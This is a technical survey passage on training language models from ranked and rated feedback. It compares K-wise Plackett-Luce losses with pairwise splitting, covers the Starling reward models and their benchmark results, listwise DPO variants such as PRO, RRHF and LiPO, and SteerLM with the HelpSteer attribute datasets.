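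The KL penalty is a loose substitute for the penalty in the theory. It depends on how probable a response is under the reference model, whereas the theory's penalty depends on how often labellers compared responses like it. The two overlap when the labelled responses come from the reference model or a closely related model. They differ for kinds of response that the reference model produces often but labellers have rarely seen, which the KL penalty does not discourage.

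Two recent papers extend the idea to whole rankings. Both build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) uses a set of plausible rankings to construct a pessimistic objective, which it approximates with a Plackett-Luce distribution over all K! orders. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) allows for errors in the labeller's ranking and guards against the ranking with the highest loss. Finding it requires no search through the orders, because it lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest.

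### Letting the learner choose what to rank

The coverage penalty can also guide labelling. A learner can ask labellers to rank the responses that the data cover poorly instead of avoiding them. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) studies an algorithm that does this. In each round, a prompt arrives, the algorithm picks up to K candidate responses to make the average uncertainty about their differences large, and a labeller ranks them. As before, the reward is linear in $d$ features and the labeller follows Plackett-Luce.

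If the algorithm asks for K responses every time, then after $T$ rounds the policy's shortfall is at most of order $d/\sqrt{KT}$, ignoring logarithms and a second term that shrinks faster. Going from pairs to eight-way rankings halves this bound. Lee and colleagues describe it as the first result in this line of work to improve with the length of the ranking. Earlier bounds, including Zhu and colleagues', stayed level or got worse as rankings got longer. Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat order $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. This is smaller than their guarantee by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so a better guarantee may be possible.

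The upper bounds for the two losses have the same main term. The second term is $d^2K^4/(\kappa T)$ for the K-wise loss and $d^2/(\kappa T)$ for splitting, where $\kappa = e^{-6B}$ and $B$ limits the size of the weights. Lee and colleagues see this as a theoretical explanation for why splitting has worked well in practice. The evidence seems weak, since both terms are only upper bounds and the $K^4$ may again come from the analysis. The bounds are also far too high to describe a realistic experiment. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation of 200 rounds with $d = 5$, $K = 5$ and $B = 1$. With those settings, ignoring constants, the second term would outweigh the first until about 20 million rounds for splitting and 8 trillion for the K-wise loss.

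In that simulation, with 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses, longer rankings helped under both losses, and splitting did better. At K = 5, the average shortfall over 20 runs was 0.02 with splitting and 0.04 with the K-wise loss. A baseline that compares only two responses at a time had shortfalls of 0.13 and 0.14 in the two settings. The losses are identical for pairs, so that 0.01 difference is probably noise, and the 0.02 difference at K = 5 is not much larger.

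Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how the algorithm picks responses. Under the K-wise loss, it judges how informative a set of responses would be by averaging over possible rankings, and it can only approximate that average. With splitting, it can compute the corresponding quantity exactly. The number of training steps may also matter. Neither version finds the maximum-likelihood fit. Both take small steps as rankings arrive, but a five-way ranking produces ten steps with splitting, one per pair, and five with the K-wise loss, one per position. The result therefore doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns fully fitted models. It shows that details of the training procedure can outweigh a theoretical advantage of a few per cent.

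Lee and colleagues also ran the algorithm on real text, using 5,000 prompts each from TREC-DL, which has 100 candidate answers per question, and Nectar, which has seven. They took 2,048 features per response from Gemma-2B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model in place of human labellers. Performance improved as K rose from 2 to 7. However, they ran only the version that splits rankings into pairs, so the result supports ranking more responses but doesn't show which loss is better.

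### A test on simulated robots

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compares the two losses directly by training a simulated robot arm, not a language model, on three tasks. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked images of the arm's attempts, three, four or five at a time, by how close each came to completing the task. The researchers then fitted a reward model to those rankings with one loss or the other and trained the arm on that model's rewards. Each run used about 728 rankings. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

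| Task | K | K-wise loss | Splitting | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% | 0.436 |
| Open a drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% | 0.883 |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% | 0.607 |
| Close a door | 3 | 40% | 44% | 0.836 |
| Close a door | 4 | 48% | 52% | 0.839 |
| Close a door | 5 | 54% | 47% | 0.830 |
| Press a button | 3 | 22% | 36% | 0.307 |
| Press a button | 4 | 41% | 45% | 0.845 |
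| Press a button | 5 | 26% | 7% | 0.045 |

Splitting has the higher average in six of the nine rows. Only one difference has a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. It favours the K-wise loss, for pressing a button at K = 5, but its p-value rises to 0.405 after correcting for nine comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues still present it as suggestive evidence for keeping the whole ranking, which is generous given the other eight results.

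The experiment couldn't have detected an advantage as small as the theory predicts. In the door task at K = 5, the five runs with splitting had success rates of 10, 25, 100, 100 and 0 per cent, which vary too much to show the effect of a few per cent more information from each ranking. The two losses also used different rankings. Paired runs shared a random seed and number of queries, but the vision-language model ranked the images that each robot produced as it learned.

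Longer rankings brought no clear benefit here either. With a single comparison between two images per query, the robots succeeded 89, 39 and 38 per cent of the time on the three tasks. A five-way ranking yields ten pairs per query instead of one, which would be much more useful if the labeller followed the Plackett-Luce model. Perhaps the vision-language model made systematic mistakes that more ranking would not average out.

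### Near-certain preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, make a different argument for rankings. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C. Once a model has learned the first two preferences, they determine the third, even if no labeller compared A with C.

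This means that when preferences are nearly unanimous, two reward models that agree closely on the training data can make very different predictions about a new pair. Suppose people prefer A to B 99 per cent of the time and B to C 2 per cent of the time. The odds, 99 and 1/49, multiply to about 2, so the model predicts that A beats C 67 per cent of the time. If the trained model puts the first probability at 98.01 per cent instead of 99, the prediction drops to 50 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, it rises to 99.5. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96 per cent for this last case, but their formula gives 99.5.)

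They prove that Plackett-Luce models with K above 2 are less sensitive than Bradley-Terry in one respect. They measure the area of the region where a small change in one input probability changes the prediction by more than $M$ times as much. For $M = 2$, this area is 0.074 for Bradley-Terry and always below 0.042 for longer rankings, and it shrinks further as K grows. They conclude that training on longer rankings may make models more robust.

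That conclusion doesn't follow for reward models. The theorem compares the probability of a pair under Bradley-Terry with the probability of an entire ranking under Plackett-Luce, and any particular ranking of many responses has a small probability to begin with. A reward model trained with the K-wise loss still gives each response one reward, and its predictions for pairs still follow Bradley-Terry. The odds multiply in the same way, so the prediction for A against C is just as fragile. Having labellers rank A, B and C together does help with either loss, because they then compare A with C directly.

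Xu and Kankanhalli trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with pairwise DPO on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds, but didn't test longer rankings. The first animal beat the second 99 per cent of the time, and they varied how often the second beat the third. The data never compared the first and third, yet the model's preference between them swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some of the swings fell outside the region where the theory predicts them, possibly because of biases the model already had.

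### If labellers do not follow Plackett-Luce

Wang, Liu and Jin prove that, under the Plackett-Luce (PL) model, K-wise rankings can cut the number of questions to labellers by a factor of roughly K, but they warn that this "might be an artifact of the PL model". Their proof uses the fact that comparisons of pairs with no response in common are independent under PL. To learn how often people prefer A to B, the algorithm shows a labeller five copies of A and five copies of B and asks for a ranking of all ten. Under PL, this gives five independent comparisons of A with B. A real person who prefers A would put all five copies of A on top, which gives only as much information as one comparison.

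The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to rankings of different responses. A labeller who likes long answers will favour every long answer in the list, so the errors in one ranking are correlated in ways that Plackett-Luce does not allow. A nine-way ranking is then worth less than 12 independent comparisons, whichever loss the developer uses. The K-wise loss is also no longer guaranteed to have the smallest variance, because that guarantee requires Plackett-Luce to be correct.

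The K-wise loss can even do worse than splitting when labellers' errors don't follow the Gumbel distribution that Plackett-Luce corresponds to. An older model, due to Thurstone, uses normal errors, and Zhu and colleagues mention that their analysis doesn't yet cover it. Under normal errors, when the K responses are nearly equal in quality, the calculated number of rankings needed to detect small differences between them is higher for the K-wise loss than for splitting, by 3.7 per cent at K = 3, 6.0 per cent at K = 4 and 10.8 per cent at K = 9.

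The reversal happens because the two losses weight first and last place differently. Gumbel errors have a long upper tail, so a mediocre response sometimes comes first by luck, but a good one rarely comes last. Last place is therefore more informative, and the K-wise loss suits these errors because it pushes hardest on the last response. Normal errors are symmetric, so first and last place are equally informative, and the pairwise loss weights them equally. At K = 4, a developer who picks the wrong loss wastes about 6 per cent of the rankings with either kind of error.

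## Ranking losses in practice: Starling and direct training on rankings

In November 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released Starling, an open chatbot, and the reward model used to train it. They fitted the reward model to a large set of rankings with the K-wise loss, so Starling tests that loss in a complete system. Two of the researchers, Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, had also developed the statistical theory of K-wise comparisons.

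### Building Starling

The Starling team used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model does the labelling that people do in RLHF. Their dataset, Nectar, has 183,000 chat prompts with seven responses each. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, the responses came from several models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B-instruct and Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4 judged them. Ranking seven responses gives 21 pairs, or about 3.8 million across the dataset. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts, with responses ranked by people.

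GPT-4 tended to favour the responses it read first and second, and The Decoder reports that the team devised its own procedure to get around this. The order in which a labeller sees the responses can distort the fitted rewards if it is linked to the responses' content. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1, and the labeller adds a bonus of 1 to whichever comes first. If the better response always comes first, the fitted gap is 2, and if it always comes second, the gap is 0. Shuffling the order gives a gap of about 0.80, because the bias then acts as noise, which shrinks the gap but leaves the better response ahead.

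Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* how they built the reward model from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, as InstructGPT's developers had done with their own model. The published code keeps only the last 2,048 tokens of the prompt and response combined, so it may cut off the original question in a long conversation.

They also warn that the reward model probably shares GPT-4's preferences, "including longer responses and certain response format". Neither the K-wise loss nor a larger dataset can remove this bias. If GPT-4 ranks the longer of two equally good answers higher, a reward model that fits the rankings well will learn to do the same, and the policy will then learn to write longer answers.

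The team trained the policy starting from OpenChat 3.5, a chatbot built on Mistral-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in multi-turn conversations out of ten, the score rose from 7.81 to 8.09. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, the figure rose from 88.51 to 91.99 per cent. At the time, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on MT-Bench. Scores for factual knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed level or fell slightly.

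GPT-4 therefore both ranked the training data and graded the results. The gains show that the policy moved towards GPT-4's preferences, but they don't establish that it became more useful to people. The team presented the result as evidence that RLAIF works when GPT-4's preferences are the target, and noted that human raters might have different preferences.

In 2024, Zhu, Frick and colleagues released a second version, *Starling-RM-34B*, which again used Nectar and the K-wise loss but started from Yi-34B-Chat, a much larger network. They compared the two reward models on up to 1,000 prompts from each of three outside datasets, counting how often each gave the better response the higher reward.

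| Test | 7B reward model | 34B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| Truthful over false answers (TruthfulQA) | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| Safe over unsafe answers (Safe-RLHF) | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| Average | 73.8% | 76.7% |

The first row is the best evidence that a reward model can learn something about human preferences from GPT-4's rankings, because people vote on Chatbot Arena between answers from two anonymous models. The safety difference is small enough to be noise.

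Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, then used PPO to train a newer release of OpenChat 3.5 against the 34B reward model. The resulting model scored 8.12 on MT-Bench, only 0.03 more than the first version. The starting model, the reward model and the training procedure had all changed, so we can't tell how much the better reward model contributed.

### Evidence about the loss itself

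Starling combined a new dataset, a strong AI labeller, a good starting chatbot and a less common loss. Any of the first three could have produced the gains by itself.

A fairly simple way to isolate the effect of the loss would be to train two reward models from Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same Nectar rankings, one with the K-wise loss and one with the rankings split into pairs, and compare them on held-out human preferences. The learning rate would need separate tuning for each. When seven responses have equal rewards, the summed pairwise loss pushes the first-ranked response up 3.5 times as hard as the K-wise loss does, so the same learning rate would produce steps of very different sizes. The model cards (the pages that accompany the released files) for the two Starling reward models and the later chatbot report no such comparison. Lee and colleagues later used Nectar to study longer rankings,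 but only by splitting them into pairs.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes another family of open reward models, does report a comparison of losses, in which the plain Bradley-Terry loss beat the alternatives the developers tried. This is only indirect evidence about rankings, but it suggests that changing the loss is not an easy way to get a better reward model.

The effect in Starling's case was probably small. If GPT-4's rankings followed the Plackett-Luce model, splitting them into pairs would lose about as much information as 20,000 of Nectar's 183,000 prompts provide. That loss would matter to a team paying people to rank responses, but a team using an AI labeller could make up for it by ranking more prompts.

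### The Starling reward models on later benchmarks

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 reward models on prompts that each came with one good and one bad response. A reward model passes an item if it scores the good response higher, so random guessing would pass about 50 per cent of items. The overall score in the table also includes older preference datasets at half weight.

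| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 71.4 | 98.0 | 45.6 | 85.8 | 58.0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.6 | 98.0 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

The smaller Starling model is nearly perfect on ordinary chat and worse than guessing on Chat Hard. Many of the hard items pair a plain, correct answer with a polished answer to a slightly different question. In one set of 92 such pairs, where GPT-4 wrote the second question, the 7B model chose the right answer 23.9 per cent of the time and the 34B model 39.1 per cent. Both models usually preferred the polished answer, which fits the developers' warning about format. The K-wise loss is unlikely to be the cause, because Tulu-2-DPO-13B, a model trained on pairs, scored 25.0 per cent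 on the same set.

Eurus-RM-7B matched the larger Starling model with about a fifth of the parameters. ArmoRM, which combines scores for several attributes, beat that Starling model by 7.6 points, but it also used a newer base model, Llama 3.

The ranking changes in *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on prompts from real users. Starling-RM-34B came third with 0.712, behind GPT-4o (0.738) and Qwen2-72B-Instruct (0.723). It was the best of the conventional reward models, which output a number, whereas GPT-4o and Qwen2 are general language models that the researchers asked to judge responses. ArmoRM scored 0.646. Starling did especially well at recognising harmless responses. In a test that requires the model to score the best response on a list above every worse one, it succeeded on 67.4 per cent of the harmlessness lists, second to GPT-4o at 68.2 per cent.

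Zhou and colleagues mention that Starling's developers trained it on K-wise rankings, but they did not test whether that helped. A simpler explanation for part of its success is that GPT-4 Turbo's scores decided which responses in the benchmark counted as better. This gives an advantage to a reward model that learned GPT-4's preferences in training. The advantage is limited, because human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels on 75 to 78 per cent of a sample.

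Neither benchmark measures how well a policy performs after training on the reward. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used each of nine reward models to train the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the results blind in 12,190 votes. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the starting model, although the differences were within the margin of error. Among the top reward models, the trained policy tended to be worse when the RewardBench score was higher. Several members of the Starling team took part in the study, but the training runs used newer, higher-scoring reward models instead of the two from Starling.

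By September 2024, other models had already overtaken Starling. Starling's base networks date from 2023, and the newest models in all three comparisons date from 2024, so these scores don't measure how good open reward models are in late 2026. The trend toward general language models doing well as judges was already visible in the *RMB* results, where they took four of the top five places.

### Putting the ranking likelihood into the policy

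In their training runs, Frick and colleagues had each reward model score 16 responses to every prompt. They kept only the top response and one other chosen at random, because their training method, DPO, takes pairs. This used one of the 120 possible pairs. A version of DPO for rankings can use all 16 responses at once.

DPO starts from the ideal policy for the standard RLHF objective, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

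$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible responses. So every reward has an ideal policy, and the policy reveals the reward up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and treats the first term as that policy's implicit reward. For the response in position $k$ of a ranking, write

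$$s_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}$$

The next step is to put these implicit rewards into the Plackett-Luce formula. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it multiplies the top and the bottom of every fraction by the same factor, so it cancels at every pick, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* notes. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL-DPO}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(\log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j} - s_k\Big)$$

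This is the K-wise loss with $s_k$ in place of the reward model's output. With K = 2 it becomes $-\log\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, the ordinary DPO loss. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses the same formula to train a model on ranked captions for a video.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every $s_k$ is zero and all orders are equally likely. With three responses ranked A, B, C, the loss is $\log 6 = 1.79$. The gradients with respect to their log-probabilities are $-0.67\beta$, $-0.17\beta$ and $+0.83\beta$. The first update therefore raises A strongly, raises B a little, and lowers C.

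The implicit rewards have a less familiar scale than a reward model's output. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has brought the three implicit rewards to 2, 1 and 0. The policy is then $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference model to write A, and about 22,000 times as likely to write B. These ratios are large because small changes compound over many tokens. If A is 200 tokens long, each token has become only about 10 per cent more likely on average.

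The loss depends only on differences between the $s_k$, so it doesn't fix how likely any response should be. The policy could make A, B and C all 22,000 times less likely without changing the loss. The lost probability would go to responses that nobody ranked, which might be better or worse. In the two-stage method, the policy writes new responses during training and the reward model scores them, so if the policy drifts towards bad responses, they may receive low rewards. PL-DPO in its basic form has no such check because it trains on a fixed set of ranked responses.

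Lambert and colleagues tested DPO-trained chatbots as reward models, using their implicit rewards to score text. Tulu-2-DPO-70B did well on RewardBench's chat questions (97.5), but on the older preference datasets it scored 52.8, barely above chance, while Starling-RM-34B scored 71.4. Good scores required the correct reference model. When they removed it and compared raw probabilities, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct's average on four of the sections fell from 82.2 to 64.2. With a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about chance. What a DPO-trained policy has learned about preferences apparently lies in how its probabilities differ from the reference model's, while its raw probabilities mostly reflect how ordinary the text is.

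### PRO, RRHF and LiPO

Three other methods train the policy directly on rankings but differ in how they score a response or penalise a wrong order.

PRO, which Song and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the Plackett-Luce likelihood but, as *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes it, applies it directly to the language model's response distribution. It scores a response by how likely the policy is to write it, instead of how much that likelihood has changed from a reference model, so it doesn't need a reference model. This is a stricter requirement, since the best response has to become more likely than the others. If A is an unusual but excellent answer and B is a common phrase, PL-DPO requires only that A become more likely relative to B than it was under the reference model, whereas PRO requires A to become more likely than B.

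RRHF (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) drops the probability model altogether. It *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) sums up as a direct penalty on disagreement between the ranking and the model's likelihoods. If $\ell_i$ is the average log-probability per token of the response in position $i$, the ranking part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{i<j} \max(0,\ \ell_j - \ell_i)$$

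The average is necessary because every token's log-probability is negative, so a plain sum would penalise long responses. Suppose A, B and C have averages of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5, and the labeller ranked A first, B second and C third. Only A and B are in the wrong order, so the loss is 0.3, and the update raises A's average and lowers B's. C doesn't contribute to the update. Once all the pairs are in the right order, this part of the loss is zero and no longer changes the model, whereas a Plackett-Luce loss keeps widening the gaps.

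LiPO (Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pairs in a ranking but gives them unequal weights. According to *Follow the Winners*, its loss is based on LambdaRank, a method from search engines, and weights each pair by its contribution to a chosen measure of ranking quality. A common measure is discounted cumulative gain, which gives most credit for getting the top of the list right. Suppose responses A, B and C have grades of 2, 1 and 0 and are already in the right order. Swapping A and B would lower the score by 0.74, swapping A and C by 1.50, and swapping B and C by only 0.13. The A–B pair therefore counts more than five times as much as the B–C pair.

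These weights can reverse the direction the policy moves. The table shows the push on each response's score when the three scores are nearly equal. A positive number means the response becomes more likely.

| Response | Plackett-Luce | Equal pair weights | LambdaRank-style weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | +0.67 | +1.00 | +1.12 |
| B | +0.17 | 0 | −0.30 |
| C (worst) | −0.83 | −1.00 | −0.82 |

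The LambdaRank-style loss lowers the middle response because it gives more weight to separating A from B than to separating B from C. Concentrating on the top of the list seems reasonable for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, but a policy never displays a list, so a search measure may not give the right weights.

A longer list is useful only if its order is reliable. Longer lists helped in Lee and colleagues' controlled experiment on Nectar but did not clearly help in Katkuri and colleagues' robot tasks. Both experiments trained a separate reward, so they are only a rough guide to direct training on rankings.

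### Changes to the ranking model and the penalty

Work from 2026 has mostly changed one of PL-DPO's two components, either the probability model for rankings or the KL penalty behind the implicit reward.

RCPO, by Tang and Feng, changes the probability model. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* describes it as a generalisation to a broader family that includes Mallows-type models. A basic Mallows model has one central ranking, and the probability of any other ranking falls by a constant factor for each pair in the wrong order. If the central ranking is A, B, C and each wrong pair divides the probability by $e$, the central ranking has probability 0.486, the same as under Plackett-Luce with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. But Mallows gives the orders B, A, C and A, C, B the same probability, 0.179, while Plackett-Luce gives them 0.216 and 0.179. So a developer who believes that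 labellers confuse the top two responses as often as the bottom two has a reason to prefer Mallows here.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* itself changes the penalty. The logarithm in DPO's implicit reward comes from the KL divergence. A more general penalty, called an f-divergence, averages some function $f(u)$ over the reference model's responses, where $u$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Repeating the derivation with this penalty gives

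$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(u) + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term cancels in the Plackett-Luce formula as before. With the usual KL penalty, $f'(u)$ is $\log u + 1$, so each doubling of a response's probability adds $0.69\beta$ to its implicit reward. If the KL divergence instead runs from the reference model to the policy, $f'(u)$ is $-1/u$. Starting from the reference model's probability, the first doubling then adds $0.5\beta$ and the second adds $0.25\beta$, while halving it instead subtracts $\beta$. Under that penalty, the policy can satisfy a ranking more easily by making bad responses rarer than by making good ones more common.

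*Follow the Winners* derives the Plackett-Luce likelihood from a different starting point, control as inference, which treats choosing good actions as a probability problem. With two responses, the derivation gives ordinary DPO. It also gives a KL penalty against a reference policy, which the ranking losses of search engines lack. This explains why the likelihood and the penalty belong together, but it doesn't show that training on a ranking works better than training on its pairs.

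*STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions, uses a loss that keeps only the first pick of the Plackett-Luce formula, in which one good response competes with several unranked worse ones. With one good response and seven bad ones, the loss at the start of training pushes the good response up with a strength of $7\beta/8$ and each bad response down with a strength of $\beta/8$. A full ranking would push far harder on whichever bad response came last. The simpler loss suits instructions with requirements that a response either meets or fails, because a labeller would have little basis for ranking the failures.

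## SteerLM: predicting several attributes and generating to order

A single reward, whether learned from pairs or whole rankings, fixes one idea of a good answer before anyone uses the model. Some users want a short answer and others a detailed one, and the reward averages over their preferences. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead fine-tunes a model on responses labelled with a separate score for each of several qualities, and the user chooses the scores when requesting a response. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning and no formula for trading one quality against another.

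The idea of generating text from explicit attributes predates SteerLM. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to at least 2017. SteerLM applied it to general-purpose chatbots, with several attributes at once.

### The four steps

Dong and colleagues start from Open Assistant, a dataset of 48,800 conversations in which volunteers scored each response on 13 attributes. They keep seven of these and convert the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9. A language model, the attribute predictor, then learns to write the scores $v$ as text after reading a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. A target might look like this:

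`quality:7,toxicity:1,humor:8,creativity:4,violence:0,helpfulness:6,not_appropriate:1`

In the second step, the predictor rescores the Open Assistant responses and scores 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset that contains only comparisons. Rescoring responses that people have already scored makes the scores more consistent, because some labellers are stricter than others and the predictor applies one standard to everything.

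The third step reverses the order. The scores now come before the response, and a new copy of the base model learns to write the response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$$

In the training text, the string of scores sits just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the string above belongs to a fairly good joke, training makes that joke more likely after the same prompt and scores. Bad responses are useful too, because they show the model what a low score looks like. To get a good answer later, the user or developer puts the desired scores in the same place. The default request in the experiments was

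`quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

In the fourth step, the model generates its own training data. Dong and colleagues list every combination of scores in the data with a quality score of 9, draw one at random for each prompt, and sample several responses. The predictor scores these responses, and the model trains on them with the predicted scores, which may differ from the ones requested.

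A 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 104.2 per cent of ChatGPT 3.5's total on 80 prompts judged by GPT-4, against 94.2 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF. The gap between SteerLM and LLaMA is weak evidence about the method, because the two models have different base networks and the RLHF version of the LLaMA model was only one point better than its fine-tuned version. The SteerLM answers were also about 60 per cent longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. Twelve volunteers who compared answers blind still leaned towards SteerLM, with an estimated win rate of 59 per cent against ChatGPT 3.5.

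A better guide to what the method does is the experiment in which they added its parts one at a time.

| Training | Score as % of ChatGPT 3.5's |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant responses without scores | 79.7 |
| + human scores | 96.2 |
| + extra training on 3,400 top-quality responses | 98.1 |
| + predicted scores in place of human ones | 102.7 |
| + HH-RLHF and a small set of identity questions | 103.7 |
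| + sampling and retraining | 104.2 |

Most of the gain comes from training the model with the scores. Without them, the model imitates good and bad responses alike, and users can't specify that they want a good one. The fourth step, which comes closest to reinforcement learning, adds only half a point.

### HelpSteer: ratings on five attributes

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected ratings on attributes that matter for most tasks, because humour and creativity have little to do with whether a summary is accurate. They generated four responses to each of 10,459 prompts, and about 200 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4. After filtering, 37,120 responses remained.

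| Attribute | What a high rating means | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | The response does what the user wanted | 1 |
| Correctness | It has no errors and leaves nothing out | 0.85 |
| Coherence | It is clear and consistent | 0.63 |
| Complexity | Its language and content need expertise | 0.24 |
| Verbosity | It is long or detailed for the question | 0.26 |

The last two attributes are descriptive, so a 4 isn't better than a 1. In one example from the annotators' instructions, the task is to summarize a text about blue light in two sentences. A response that only copies the first sentence gets 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence. A single overall rating wouldn't show that the response is perfectly clear but no help at all.

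Annotators rate each response separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of responses. Dong and colleagues estimate that this costs about a tenth as much as collecting comparisons, but that is too favourable because they count every pair in a ranking as a separate annotation, and a labeller who ranks nine responses does not make 36 separate judgements. Ratings also fix the zero point, so a request for "helpfulness 4" can mean the same thing on every prompt.

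For the HelpSteer experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B with SteerLM, using a 13B attribute predictor. They replaced the predictor's text output with one numerical output per attribute, which worked better, and dropped the fourth step because it helped so little. They trained the policy only on responses from Open Assistant. They used HelpSteer to train the predictor, which then added the five new scores to those responses. The baselines also used Llama 2 70B, and the RLHF baseline had a 13B reward model.

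| Training of Llama 2 70B | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |
| RLHF on HH-RLHF comparisons | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 |
| SteerLM without the HelpSteer attributes | 6.90 | 0.539 | 825 |
| Fine-tuning without scores | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |

SteerLM beat RLHF by 0.33 on MT-Bench with about a fifth of the computing time (1,536 GPU-hours against 7,168). Twelve volunteers preferred its answers to the RLHF model's in 62.9 per cent of comparisons. But the two models were trained on different human judgements. In the fourth row, SteerLM's policy is trained only on the Open Assistant attributes, and it scores below RLHF and slightly below DPO on the same dataset. So the lead over RLHF seems to come from the HelpSteer ratings at least as much as from SteerLM itself. Length may have helped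 too, since the default request set verbosity to 4 and GPT-4 was again the judge.

Published results disagree on how natural SteerLM's text is. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the fine-tuned model it started from and reached a very high perplexity, a sign of unnatural text. In *HelpSteer*, SteerLM's answers had the lowest perplexity of all the models. The version that drifted differed from the original, which trains its predictor on human ratings and fine-tunes on existing responses, so the original may not have the same problem.

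### What a request changes

When Wang and colleagues raised the requested verbosity, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity had much less effect, moving the reading level from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

Dong and colleagues' test of toxicity shows a similar weakness. They gave their model 100 prompts known to provoke bad answers and measured toxicity with a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.063 when they requested toxicity 0 and 0.104 when they requested 9, the maximum. The score rose with the requested level, but most answers were evidently not toxic even at the maximum. The humour setting had a more abrupt effect. When asked to tell a joke with humour at 6 or below, the model replied that it didn't know any, and at 9 it told one.

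The reason is that the loss trains the model to reproduce a given response after that response's scores, but doesn't measure whether the model's own responses earn the requested scores. If a score helps little in predicting the next word, the model can mostly ignore it with little increase in the loss. The fourth step doesn't fix this, because a response that misses the request gets new labels and becomes another example to imitate, while nothing makes it less likely under the original request.

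### SteerLM 2.0

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, address this flaw by working out which policy would meet the request and training towards it. Let $a$ be the requested scores. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid a, x) = \frac{P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} P(a \mid x,y')\,P(y' \mid x)} \;\propto\; P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

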